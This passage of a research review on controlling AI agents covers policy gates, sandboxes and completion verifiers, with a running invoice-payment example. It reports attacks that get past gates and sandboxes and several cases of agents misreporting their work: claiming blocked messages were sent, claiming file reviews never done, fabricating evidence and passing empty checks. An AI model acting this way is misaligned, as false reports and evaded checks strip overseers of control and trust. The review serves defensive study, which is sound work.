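Fernandez also described part of the protocol in TLA+, a language for writing down a system's possible states and the steps between them. A program called a model checker then explores every state the system can reach within set bounds, looking for one that breaks a stated rule. Two of these rules are that no approved request has a score above 39 and that the gate denies everything from a locked-out agent. Other rules cover what must happen eventually, for example that an agent that keeps flooding the gate will be refused.

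With one agent and a log of at most seven entries, the checker explored about 3.1 million distinct states and found no violation. A run with two agents and a longer log covered 4.29 billion states in ten and a half hours and found no safety violations, but it stopped before finishing because the disk was full. The paper's abstract calls two-agent safety "verified", which is too strong for an unfinished search. In a smaller two-agent run, the checker reported a violation of the "eventually" rules but ran out of memory before it could produce the sequence of steps that led to it. Fernandez attributes the violation to the short log, which filled up before either agent had made enough requests to trigger a refusal. That explanation is plausible, but he has confirmed those rules only for a single agent.

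These results show that the modelled rules work as intended within the bounds the checker explored. The model omits the context and history terms of the score. It uses a fixed delegation chain and checks only that no agent delegates to itself, not that permissions narrow at each step. It also assumes that nobody tampers with the log and that every update is indivisible. Fernandez tests the actual software separately, with sample requests and expected answers.

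For the invoice company, the most likely faults are outside the model. An employee could put an account in the wrong sensitivity class, or another program could hold the bank password. Fernandez claims only to have checked selected properties of a bounded model, and he declines to call the protocol "formally verified".

He also tested a failure that can occur even when every rule works. If a program upstream of the gate strips out the risk information, dangerous requests look harmless. The gate originally approved 6 of 20 test requests and referred or denied the rest, but it approved all 20 when the risk information was removed. His remedy is a monitor that raises an alert when the share of referrals and denials becomes very low or drops sharply. A drop could also mean that the agents have started to behave better. The company could check by having the gate evaluate, without executing, a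 payment it should refuse, and the protocol's software has a function for such tests.

### One record across several platforms

Some of the invoice company's agents may run on software it doesn't control. The same payment could appear as a typed command on one platform, a tool call on another and a change of session state on a third. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* proposes a record, called an action certificate, that has the same structure on every platform.

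The system builds the certificate over five checkpoints. It evaluates the action, opens the record, notes the assumptions behind the action, waits for any approval and adds the outcome. An assumption might be that the ledger showed the invoice as unpaid at 14:00. If the payment turns out to be a duplicate, the company can see whether the preparer ignored the ledger or the ledger was wrong. The certificate also records who owns the action's destination, whether the agent used a company or a personal account, and whether anyone can reverse the result.

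The certificate's most useful addition is a field for how enforceable the approval was. One platform may hold a payment until an employee clicks "approve", while another may send its records only after the money has gone. Both could show "approved" in a log, but the certificate puts them in different classes. It has further classes for cases where another system enforced the decision or where the platform ran the action without any firm gate. The certificate can't make a platform wait for approval, but it can keep a reader from mistaking a record sent after the payment for a control that could have stopped it.

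The evaluation replayed 24 scenarios on each of four kinds of platform, and the system chose the expected outcome in all 96 cases. It chose correctly in 87.5% of cases without the information about destinations, and in 91.7% without the enforceability classes. The company behind the system built the benchmark and keeps the cases private, so the perfect score mainly shows that the software follows its own design. Receipt completeness, the share of expected receipts that arrived from the platforms, was only 0.516 because the test deliberately included platforms that report after the fact. A common format can't supply evidence that those platforms never produced.

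### Microsoft's toolkit and specification

Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit as a public preview. According to Microsoft's description as of April 2026, the toolkit sits between an agent and the tools it reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools. It scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model reads them, applies written rules to every call and inspects what the tool returns. It also gives each agent a cryptographic identity and keeps a log that chains each entry to the previous one, so that later tampering can be detected.

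The Agent Control Specification, a newer module of the toolkit, sets out when and how a runtime should consult its policy. Microsoft defines eight points for doing so: when the agent starts and stops, when input arrives and output leaves, and before and after each model call and tool call. At each point, the runtime passes the policy a "snapshot" of the current circumstances and receives one of four verdicts: allow, warn, deny or escalate. If the evaluation itself fails, the system must fail closed.

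The specification keeps no record of earlier calls, approvals or running totals, so the snapshot must include them. The specification could enforce the €10,000 limit only if the runtime supplied the correct total each time. A rule that mistakenly treated a missing total as zero would let all three payments through.

Microsoft's claims for the two products go further than its evidence. Microsoft says a team can change agent frameworks without rewriting its policy. It shows one rule against emailing outsiders giving the same verdict in two programming languages, and it has tests that compare verdicts in others. But all of these use identical snapshots, and a new framework might not collect the same information. Microsoft also says the toolkit fully covers seven of the ten main MCP risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, but this is the company's assessment of its own product.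 In its internal test of 60 prompts, 45 of them attacks, the policy violation rate was 26.67% with instructions alone. This supports having some kind of gate, but Microsoft's account does not include the rate with the toolkit switched on.

### Who writes the rules

Microsoft wants a security team to write and audit the policy in one place, instead of leaving each development team to put rules in its own prompts and code. InfoQ's gateway also keeps the policy outside the application, so the rules can change without a new gateway release. At the invoice company, though, the finance department has to decide how much it may pay out in a day and which suppliers need extra scrutiny, and someone then has to translate those decisions into code.

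Translating a written policy into code can introduce mistakes, and the InfoQ article contains an example. Its text says that the policy permits changes from 09:00 to 17:00 UTC, but the printed code uses New York time. A gate running that code would enforce the wrong hours every working day without any error message. Another rule blocks destructive plans by looking for file names that end in "-destroy.plan", so it would miss a destructive plan with a different name. Policies therefore need tests and a second reader.

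### Calls that never reach the gate

The gate has no effect on calls that bypass it. If the preparer can run general commands and finds the bank password in a file, it can pay anyone. Microsoft lists unregistered tool servers among the risks that its toolkit only partly covers. InfoQ also warns that teams will bypass a slow gateway, and sets a target of less than 100 milliseconds for each policy decision.

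The company has already reserved the bank credential for the executor. It can close most of these routes by also asking the bank to refuse connections from anything but the executor. It can look for payments made through the remaining routes by comparing the bank statement with the gate's receipts each evening, since a payment without a receipt must have gone around the gate.

### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

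Tool calls that are each acceptable can cause harm in combination. In Microsoft's example, an agent with access to Slack can harmlessly post a meeting summary, but the same permission becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. A rule that checks only the Slack message may allow it. As of April 2026, Microsoft's toolkit did not check for harmful combinations of individually permitted calls, though the company planned to add this. The newer specification can support such checks if the snapshot records what the agent has read and someone has written a rule that uses that information.

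A gate with memory also catches only the patterns its designers anticipated. A thief who takes two payments of €4,800 a day stays within both of the company's limits and has €48,000 after five days. A weekly limit would stop the theft sooner, but it would also hold up honest payments in a busy week, because a limit on totals can't distinguish false invoices from genuine ones.

Circumstances can also change after the gate has approved a call. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* tested this with simulated robots whose conditions drifted during an action. All unsafe actions continued when checks ran only beforehand, but monitoring during the action reduced that share to 22.2%. A single bank transfer finishes too quickly for monitoring to help, but a batch of 200 payments takes longer, so the executor should repeat its last check before each payment.

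## How much harm does separating proposal from execution prevent, and at what cost?

Jing found that models given only a written instruction permitted most dangerous operations. Jing also tested a system that puts software between the agent and the computer. The complete system cut the success rate of disguised attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. The operating system's file restrictions caused all of those refusals and the last part of the reduction, so dividing the roles accounts for only part of the reduction.

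The system has four roles. A planner drafts actions, and a policy gate marks each one "allow", "ask" or "deny". An executor runs only actions the gate has cleared, after checking that the approval is unused and matches the action. An auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved.

Jing assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, so each test case starts with a finished proposal. The 313 cases fall into five groups:

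- 54 ordinary tasks that the system should allow
- 74 openly dangerous operations
- 122 disguised versions of forbidden operations
- 31 attempts to change something after approval, or to misuse an approval
- 32 faults, such as a missing policy file, that should make the system refuse

Five of the disguised attacks could not have run on the test machine under any policy. Jing left them out of the main results, which therefore cover 117 attacks.

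When the gate returns "ask", a person should decide whether the action runs, and no reply counts as refusal. For the main results, however, Jing counted every "ask" as if the action had run, pessimistically assuming that the agent approves its own requests. A company with an attentive approver should get better results than these.

### What each layer stopped

| Controls between agent and computer | Disguised attacks that succeeded (of 117) | Ordinary tasks refused (of 54) |
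|---|---|---|
| None | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Text-matching gate | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| Full architecture | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| Full architecture, plus a check of file contents before execution | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| All of the above, plus the operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The text-matching gate, which compares a command with written patterns, made the biggest difference. The full architecture stopped another 15 attacks, but it differs from the simple gate in several ways, including how it handles errors and which kinds of request it accepts, so the test can't show which change helped. Another variant accepted only typed requests, and 4 of 18 attacks (22.2%) succeeded against it. That result isn't directly comparable with the others because the remaining attacks exist only as text commands.

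Nine out of 117 is a share of a list that Jing compiled, so it is not the chance that the next attack will succeed. The gate returns the same result for the same request every time, so an attacker who finds one of the nine can keep using it.

In a separate count, which appears to cover the 74 undisguised dangerous operations, the complete system also wrongly allowed 23.0%, compared with 31.1% for the text-matching gate alone. Some of these allowed operations may be "ask" verdicts that Jing counted as executed, though a human approver could still have stopped them.

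### Why the last drop belongs to the sandbox

The last two systems in the table have the same roles, rules and approvals and differ only in the sandbox. Adding it stopped 27 attacks that had succeeded before, and none of the attacks that had failed before then succeeded.

A gate has to predict from a request what it will do to the computer. The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits when a program tries to change a file, so the exact file is already known. The sandbox can therefore block a misleading request that the gate approved.

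Jing's 7.7% comes from a behavioural model, a set of assumptions about what the sandbox would refuse, rather than from running every case in a real sandbox. As a check, Jing ran 94 of the attacks for real against a relocated copy of the system. Only 66 of these runs showed whether the sandbox had held, and in five of those 66 (7.6%) the attack took effect.

The match with 7.7% is mostly luck. The model had predicted 3.0% for the same 66 attacks, and none of the attacks it predicted would take effect was among the five that did. The real failures were also milder than one would assume from the rate. Three of the five deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and only one actually escaped the sandbox.

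Switching the real sandbox off gives better evidence. Jing compared 88 attacks with the sandbox on and off. The sandbox blocked 45 attacks that went through when it was off, and no attack went through only when it was on. So the model is unreliable about which attacks the sandbox stops, but the sandbox did stop about half of them.

### The work it refused, and the running costs

The model of the sandbox at first refused 11 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 20.4%. Jing reviewed the refusals and found that five of the tasks only read files, which the real sandbox permits, but the model had treated them as writing. That left six refusals, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly lie between 5.2% and 22.2%.

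Jing traces the six refusals to a mismatch between the gate and the sandbox. The gate lets the agent write to its workspace and to an area for temporary files, but the sandbox permits writing only in the current session's working folder. At the invoice company, the preparer might get permission to save a draft in a shared folder and then receive an error from the operating system. Making the permitted locations match could fix this, so the 11.1% is not an unavoidable result of separating roles. Loosening the sandbox to match the gate might let some attacks through again, but Jing did not test that.

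The gate costs little to run because it doesn't use a language model, whereas the models in the instruction-only test cost an average of $0.22 per decision. Searching the log is a bigger concern because the log keeps growing. A system that makes a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines within a month or two. At that size, finding a newly issued approval took about 164 milliseconds. Jing cut this to under one millisecond by starting the search from the newest entry, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds.

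### The comparison with instructions alone

The three models with only an instruction refused almost no legitimate work and stopped almost no disguised attacks.

| System | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, instruction only | 59 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, instruction only | 56 of 59 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5, instruction only | 53 of 59 | 1 of 30 |
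| Complete system with sandbox | 9 of 117 | 6 of 54 |

The gap in blocked attacks is too large to dismiss, but the rows come from different tests. The models were tested on a sample of 150 cases and the complete system on all 313, and a fair comparison would use the same cases for both. Each model's result is the majority verdict over five runs, which often disagreed, while the gate checked each case once. An unreadable answer from a model also counts as work not done, but the gate always returns a readable verdict.

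The table also distorts the models' results by counting "ask" as permission, even though a model that asked for approval was following its instruction. On ordinary tasks, Opus 5 requested confirmation in 28.0% of its calls and DeepSeek's model in 62.7%. If a person had been there to answer, the models might have stopped more attacks, but they would also have interrupted far more legitimate work than the table shows.

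### Faults that appeared only in testing

Jing found four programming faults by running the benchmark. Reviewing the design had revealed none of them.

- **A broken feature that looked like strictness.** A mistake in the code made two kinds of request crash every time. The system treated each crash as a refusal, so it seemed safer than it was.
- **Approvals that did not cover the file's contents.** The gate approved a request without fixing the contents of the file that would run. In a live test, altered files deleted a decoy in two of seven trials. After the fix, none of the seven ran.
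- **Reusable approvals.** The system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to use an approval again. Making each approval valid once raised this to 100%.
- **Lost log records.** When several processes wrote to the log at the same time, some of their entries disappeared.

In the benchmark, checking a file's contents just before execution raised the share of blocked attacks in the 31 post-approval cases from 61.3% to 90.3%. The check made no difference to the 117 disguised attacks, because those don't depend on changing anything after approval.

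The log lost 9.66% of its records with two simultaneous writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. If the invoice company's four agents all wrote to such a log at once, about a fifth of the entries could be lost, perhaps including an approval that an investigator later needs. Making the writers take turns eliminated the loss, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The main benchmark would not have exposed this fault, because it runs one case at a time and its log was complete.

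Even after these repairs, the system failed closed in only 87.5% of the fault cases, so a missing or damaged component could still lead it to permit an action it should have refused.

### What the study cannot show about separate agents

The study is still a preprint, and one person designed the system, built the attacks and judged the results, all on one Windows computer. Jing also leaves out collusion between agents, which is the known weakness of separating duties.

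The results also can't show whether dividing the work among agents makes harmful proposals less common, because every case begins with a finished proposal. They measure checks outside the model, and the same gate and sandbox could be used with a single agent.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, studied that earlier stage. In their defence, one agent reads email but has no privileged tools. It passes a summary in a fixed format to a second agent, which can send email but never sees the original messages. When they tested the defence with and without its parts, isolating the agents contributed most, and the fixed format was not enough by itself. This is compatible with Jing's result for the sandbox, because isolation can prevent a harmful proposal, while a sandbox limits what a proposal can do once made.

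### Do other tests of rule-based gates agree?

Several other teams have measured rule-based gates, usually their own. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules, each with an event, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm.

They report that their rules stopped unsafe code in over 90% of cases, but their detailed results support only the weaker claim that the rules flagged over 90% of programs, some of them harmless. An agent received 750 risky programming requests and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of those programs. In two of the 25 categories, the agent's code did not contain the fault it was supposed to have. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, which is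 probably the source of the reported figure. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless, so about one flag in six interrupted a person unnecessarily.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues applied rules to simulated household robots. The rules reduced the share of dangerous instructions the robots carried out from as much as 78.57%, depending on the type of hazard, to zero. Completion of safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%, and checking a rule took less than three milliseconds.

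The researchers had descriptions of the hazards when they wrote these rules, so the tests provide little evidence of how the rules would handle hazards that nobody anticipated. When a language model wrote the rules, it sometimes banned too much. One of its rules stopped the robot from pouring any liquid, which would also prevent it from watering a houseplant.

The downside was much larger in the trading simulation in *Governance-as-a-Service* (Gaurav, Heikkonen and Chaudhary, 2025). Its gate checks each trade that a language model proposes and lowers the agent's trust score when a trade breaks a rule. Even with no attacker present, the gate blocked 33 of 42 trades, each because it would have put more than 5% of the portfolio into one position. When the simulation included agents that deliberately broke rules, the gate blocked 693 trades.

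Gaurav and colleagues say the gate kept the system productive, which is hard to reconcile with its blocking 79% of ordinary trades. The simulation also counts breaking a rule as harm, so it can't show whether the blocked trades would have lost money. In a separate comparison, 95% of the actions the gate blocked were harmful, and it blocked 90% of all harmful actions. For a keyword filter, the figures were 78% and 70%. But the team used its own simulations and rules, and described the gate inconsistently. In the main text, breaking the strictest rules always leads to a block, while in an appendix a highly trusted agent gets only a warning.

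The team also tried three kinds of attack on its own gate. The attacks succeeded 35% to 50% of the time before the team changed the rules, and 10% to 20% of the time afterward. The team retested with the same attacks, so the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

In these studies, as in Jing's, rules outside the model could stop much of the harm described. The results differ on how much the rules disrupt ordinary work, which depends on how often that work breaks them. Jing's gate blocked none of the ordinary tasks, while the trading gate blocked most of them. The invoice company's limit of €5,000 per payment would cause little disruption if most invoices were for €800, but if most were for €8,000, the gate would block most of the company's payments while working as designed.

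Progent, whose rules adapt to each task, is among the defenses that reduce task completion least. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) quotes its results on AgentDojo. Without an attack, agents completed 76.3% of tasks with Progent and 79.4% without it. Under attack, Progent raised completion from 54.0% to 61.3%, presumably because an agent that can't carry out a planted instruction is more likely to return to the user's task.

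Defences that try to recognise malicious text can interfere more with legitimate work. In a comparison on 76 AgentDojo tasks, *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports that such a detector cut attack success to 7.9%, but also cut completion of legitimate tasks from 67.1% to 42.1%. Having a model choose the permitted tools in advance cut attack success to 6.5% without reducing completion of legitimate tasks. However, Shi and colleagues found on the same benchmark that choosing tools in advance reduced legitimate work.

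The way a study counts attacks can also change its result. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates, compares AgentDojo's own score with a count of malicious actions that ran. For one model in the Slack tasks, the official score was 10.5% with the gate in place, although no malicious action had run. In the banking tasks, both measures were zero, but planted instructions had caused payments to people the user already paid, which neither measure counted.

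A test with five cooperating agents suggests that where checks happen matters too. In *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a system that followed data as it moved between agents prevented 98.3% of 5,000 artificial violations, compared with 78.8% for checks at each agent's boundary.

### A gate and a sandbox on the same tasks

Jing's benchmark adds the sandbox last, so it can't show what a sandbox would achieve alone. Singh and Srinivasa tested each control separately and then together. They gave a coding agent, running on a small local model, 18 tasks with planted attacks and 12 legitimate tasks, and ran each task twice.

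| Controls | Harmful runs (of 36) | Legitimate runs completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| Gate | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 12 |
| Both, with a separate program sending approved messages | 4 | 24 |
| Same, plus a check of message contents | 2 | 24 |

As in Jing's study, the gate roughly halved the harm and refused no legitimate work, while the sandbox stopped more attacks but also blocked some legitimate tasks. The sandbox had no network connection, so all 12 legitimate runs that needed to upload something failed. The zero in the table is only partly due to the sandbox, because that configuration also checked some calls before they ran. Some attacks failed even on an undefended agent, and these do not count as attacks that a defence stopped.

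To restore the uploads, the researchers let a program outside the sandbox send any message the gate had approved. All the legitimate tasks then succeeded. However, four runs leaked a secret because the gate had checked where each message was going but not what it contained. The reference line on the invoice company's payments could leak secrets in the same way. Checking the contents reduced the harmful runs to two, both on the same task.

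A follow-up with existing products gave similar results. With SafeAgents as the gate, 4 of 8 usable attack runs caused harm, compared with 10 of 12 with neither restriction. With a restrictive sandbox from OpenShell, none of the 12 attack runs caused harm, but two of the four legitimate runs failed. SafeAgents can use a language model to judge doubtful calls, and failures of that judge made 12 of the 80 runs unusable.

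Singh and Srinivasa then tried a much stricter rule that permitted only a few exact messages. It blocked both attack runs and both legitimate ones. The legitimate messages contained the right information, but a line break was written differently. When the researchers allowed for such differences, both legitimate messages went through and both attacks still failed. A rule like this suits an agent that always sends the same status report, but it would not work for one that writes to suppliers about their invoices.

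Under the strict rule, the agent also reported that it had successfully sent each of the four blocked messages. A count of refusals would miss this drawback.

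## Who decides that an agent's task is finished?

The agent that reported sending four messages, all of which the gate had blocked, did no damage with its tools. The harm would come later, when someone relied on the report. In many systems, such a report is enough to end a task. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites an agent runtime that DeepSeek published in August 2026. Its documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

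### A false report needs no harmful action

An action gate examines tool calls, so it cannot stop the invoice company's executor from reporting a payment that it never sent to the bank. Conversely, an executor can pay a thief and report the payment accurately.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims with the databases the agents were supposed to change. In simulated customer service, agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they had failed and 47% of the shop tasks they had failed. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. Advani suggests that the customer's check may explain the difference, but says more settings of this kind are needed to confirm it.

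Newer models also overstate their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even though reading a single line of a file counted as opening it. In 409 of those runs it explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 213 it did not mention that it had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

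*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent may complete a task and still misreport what it saw or what its files contain.

### Who may claim and who may accept

Nguyen and Tran's runtime takes the decision away from the agent that did the work. These are its main roles:

| Role | What it may do | Limit on its authority |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Assign work, keep the named owner up to date, start verification, report the outcome | May not quietly do the work itself |
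| Worker | Do the task, submit claims and evidence | May not accept its own claim |
| Verifier | Read the claim and evidence, accept or withhold | May not change the work |
| Diagnostic reviewer | Examine unclear or risky cases, demand a challenge or a different route | Does not accept claims |
| Escalation board | Settle what is still unclear after the diagnostic review | Takes no case before that review |

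Other roles gather evidence or map out the project, and have no say in whether the work is accepted. If a worker reports that a task is only partly done, the coordinator may not report it as finished. The coordinator also starts the verification, so if it completed the missing part itself, it would be arranging the check on its own work.

The ban on repairs by the verifier adds a round of work when the evidence is wrong, but it keeps the mistake and its correction visible. Suppose the executor attaches the confirmation for the wrong invoice, and the verifier finds the right one, swaps it in and accepts the claim. Nobody has checked the verifier's choice, and the log shows an ordinary success with no sign of the executor's mistake. Nguyen and Tran describe this as the point where "independent confirmation turns into self-repair". Their verifier has to send the claim back instead.

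Bhardwaj and colleagues set two more requirements for an independent check. The worker must not be able to edit the check's code, and the check must not read the worker's account of what it did. Nguyen and Tran's verifier reads the worker's claim along with the evidence. If the verifier is a language model, a confident claim could influence it even if it shares none of the worker's errors.

### Eleven conditions

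The verifier works from *packets*, structured records that each have an owner and a version. The common-ground packet holds the goal, the criteria for success, the accepted facts and the open questions. The claim packet records what the worker says it has done. The evidence packet lists the supporting material and what is missing. A worker can't file the claim packet after giving its answer, because an investigator then couldn't tell what information the verifier had.

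The acceptance rule for a claim c is

Accept(c) = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φ₁₁,

where ∧ means "and". The verifier accepts the claim only if all eleven conditions hold:

1. The claim matches the current goal and criteria for success.
2. A claim packet exists and declares the task done, not partly done or unfixed.
3. Verification ran in the required mode.
4. The evidence reaches the required minimum.
5. The responsible owner and the accountable party are clear.
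6. The facts behind the claim are up to date.
7. No earlier reason for blocking the claim remains.
8. If the task needed escalation, the diagnostic reviewer saw it before the board did.
9. Someone has dealt with any serious warning or dismissed it under the policy.
10. No recovery is still in progress.
11. Nobody with a veto is using it.

Strong evidence can't make up for a missing owner, because the rule requires every condition to pass instead of adding up scores. Missing information also counts as a failure. A rule this strict can withhold sound claims. If each of the 11 conditions wrongly failed for 1% of sound claims, independently of the others, the gate would withhold 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10.5%, of sound claims.

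The sixth condition matters when something changes between the check and the decision. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which describes a similar system for software work, reports one case in which the workflow stopped instead of reusing an approval and test results that were out of date. At the invoice company, the supplier might issue a corrected invoice while the verifier is still checking the old one.

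### One claim, from blocked to accepted

Nguyen and Tran illustrate the process with an invented trace. The packaging invoice would go through the same steps.

1. The runtime creates the task. The common-ground packet gives the goal (pay €4,800 once), the criterion (the bank confirms the payment) and the owner.
2. The executor submits a claim that it has paid the invoice. As evidence, it attaches the payment request it sent to the bank.
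3. The verifier blocks the claim, because a request doesn't prove that the bank moved the money.
4. The runtime creates a recovery packet, which records what went wrong, the next action and who must take it. Here the next action is to look up the payment at the bank by its reference number, not to send it again.
5. The executor adds the bank's confirmation and submits the claim again. The verifier checks all eleven conditions and accepts it.

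An agent may fail at the fourth step. In one task in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), the agent failed all five runs because it kept retrying a forbidden action that a gate blocked each time, instead of finding a permitted plan. Nguyen and Tran's recovery packet counts retries, but the monitor meant to detect endless retries is only partly built.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a limit for their own design. If agent v may make at most mᵥ attempts in a round, and the whole system may send finished work back for repair at most R times, then

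total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σ mᵥ.

Four agents with three attempts each can make up to 12 attempts before any repair and 12 more after each of two repairs, so the total can't exceed 36. The repair limit has to cover the whole system because each repair restores the agents' attempts. If every agent had its own limit, two agents could keep sending work back to each other forever.

### Success, blocked, failed and skipped

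Each verification ends in one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | All eleven conditions hold | The bank has confirmed the payment | The company may close the file |
| Blocked | The claim is not acceptable yet, but the agents can repair it | The confirmation is missing | Recovery, with a named owner |
| Failed | The work cannot continue safely within the task | The supplier's account no longer exists | The work stops, or a person considers a rollback |
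| Skipped | The verifier has not accepted the claim, and the runtime has not yet chosen between repairing and stopping | The confirmation shows a different amount, and nobody has decided what to do | The claim stays open |

The name "skipped" is confusing, since the verification did run. Recording it as an outcome keeps such claims in the statistics. The runtime also publishes a simpler status, "accepted" or "withheld", which combines the last three outcomes. Anyone who sees only that status can't tell a claim that needs one more document from a task that has to stop.

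None of the four outcomes is reserved for a broken check. Bhardwaj and colleagues' design gives a gate a separate verdict for cases it cannot judge, such as when its own reference data are missing. An empty file from the worker doesn't get this verdict, because producing that file was the worker's job. At the invoice company, a separate verdict would prevent the runtime from sending the executor to repair a correct payment when the fault was an unreadable ledger.

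### What 1,791 successes out of 1,800 means

Nguyen and Tran analysed 1,801 verification events from their runtime. After they excluded one test event with no recorded outcome, 1,791 of the remaining 1,800 (99.5%) were successes, meaning that the verification ended in acceptance. This rate does not show how many of the accepted claims were true, since a gate that accepted everything would score 100%.

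The figure also mixes very different events:

| Source of events | Total | Success | Blocked | Failed | No outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production (real work) | 17 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests, drills and other non-production events | 1,784 | 1,782 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 1,801 | 1,791 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

In real work, the gate accepted only about half of the claims it examined. The other events hardly tested whether it could reject claims, since the one failure among them was a planned drill. Of the 1,801 events, 1,762 came from a single burst of reporting, so they do not show how the system behaves over time.

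It isn't clear whether the eight blocks were correct, because the released records give only a generic reason for blocking. A task can also produce several events, such as a block and a later success, so the 99.5% isn't a share of tasks. In a separate count of 69 production tasks, 11 had at least one verification event. All four of the tasks marked complete had been through verification, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. The researchers could not calculate how many finished tasks overall had bypassed the gate, because their task records and event records don't match up.

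They also ran no comparison without the gate, had no real rollback to study, and did not measure time or cost. They state all these limits and claim only that the gate makes decisions about completion open to inspection.

### The checker that gave 518 warnings

The runtime has a second, advisory checker, which applies written rules to many of the same conditions. Nguyen and Tran tested it in "shadow mode", recording its verdicts without letting them affect any task. Its results on 2,044 samples look excellent by one measure and terrible by another:

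- It agreed with the final outcome in 1,526 of 1,548 comparable cases, or 98.58%.
- Only 2 of its 518 warnings, or 0.39%, matched a claim that was actually blocked.

| Checker's verdict | Actually blocked | Not recorded as blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 2 | 516 | 518 |
| Safe to proceed | 0 | 1,526 | 1,526 |

Blocked claims were so rare that high agreement is weak evidence that a checker can catch them. A checker that never gave a warning would have been right in 2,042 of the 2,044 cases (99.9%) but would have missed both blocked claims.

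Rarity alone can't reconcile the two figures, though, because 516 unconfirmed warnings are a quarter of the sample. If each one counted as a disagreement, agreement across the whole sample would be 1,528 out of 2,044, or 74.8%. The published 98.58% leaves out 496 cases that had no comparable final outcome. The remaining 1,548 cases contain 22 disagreements, so at least 494 of the 516 unconfirmed warnings must be among the cases left out. Some of those warnings may have been correct. Nguyen and Tran suggest finding out by collecting more blocked cases from real work and having people judge them without knowing the checker's verdict.

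Until then, letting this checker block claims would hold up a quarter of them to catch two bad ones, so the researchers keep it advisory. Even an advisory checker could slow the work under the ninth condition, if its warnings counted as serious and someone had to deal with each one.

### Well-documented false claims

Most of the eleven conditions check whether the right records exist. The runtime can confirm that a claim packet is present, that it names an owner and that no recovery is open, without checking whether the supplier has received its money. The first and fourth conditions come closest to testing the actual outcome, but an executor could meet the evidence requirement with a forged confirmation that has every field filled in. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026), which describes a system that checks agents' changes against formal rules, reports that one agent fabricated evidence during software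 work.

Bhardwaj and colleagues identify two ways in which a reasonable-looking check can pass bad work. They call one of them *vacuity*. One of their own gates checked a set of accounts by requiring that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger meets both requirements, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. The repaired gate also checks that the original transactions are still there.

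The other fault is *self-attestation*, where the worker controls the value that the gate checks. If the executor sets a field to "paid" and the gate reads that field, the executor has in effect approved its own claim. The gate should check the payment with the bank instead.

The researchers found 47 vacuous gates in their own published catalogue, all of which had passed review. After being repaired, the gates accepted none of 209 deliberately ruined pieces of work. The researchers then damaged the work in new ways, and the same gates accepted 23.3% of it. The first test had shown only that the gates could catch the faults their designers had used when repairing them.

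Fixed rules can also miss errors of meaning, such as when the executor attaches a genuine bank confirmation for a different €4,800 invoice. In tests reported in *VReAct* (2026), a language model acting as judge rejected some answers that had passed every rule-based gate, for example because the evidence concerned the wrong person or thing.

Language models are also unreliable judges of whether an agent has finished its task. Advani tested five on customer-service agents, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even with the full task specification. The models were more likely to judge a task complete if the agent ended with a confident message.

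A company can still add a judge safely if it accepts a claim only when both the judge and the fixed rules accept it. The judge can then only reject claims that the rules would have accepted, so it can't add false acceptances, although it may reject some true claims.

### The precedent of release gates

Nguyen and Tran take as their precedent the tests that software teams run before a release. A change can advance only if it passes, however sure the programmer is that it works. This precedent supports taking the decision away from the worker. It gives less support to a gate that reads documents, because a software team's server runs the tests and so produces the evidence itself. Nguyen and Tran say their design isn't meant to replace such tests. The invoice company could follow the precedent more closely by having the completion gate query the bank directly.

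The timing of the check also matters. Gorinevski points out that in ordinary release systems, a faulty change is often already in the shared code while the tests run, so other agents may build on it. Nidus avoids this by running its checks before it saves the change. For the same reason, the invoice company should mark an invoice as paid in the ledger only after the gate has accepted the claim.

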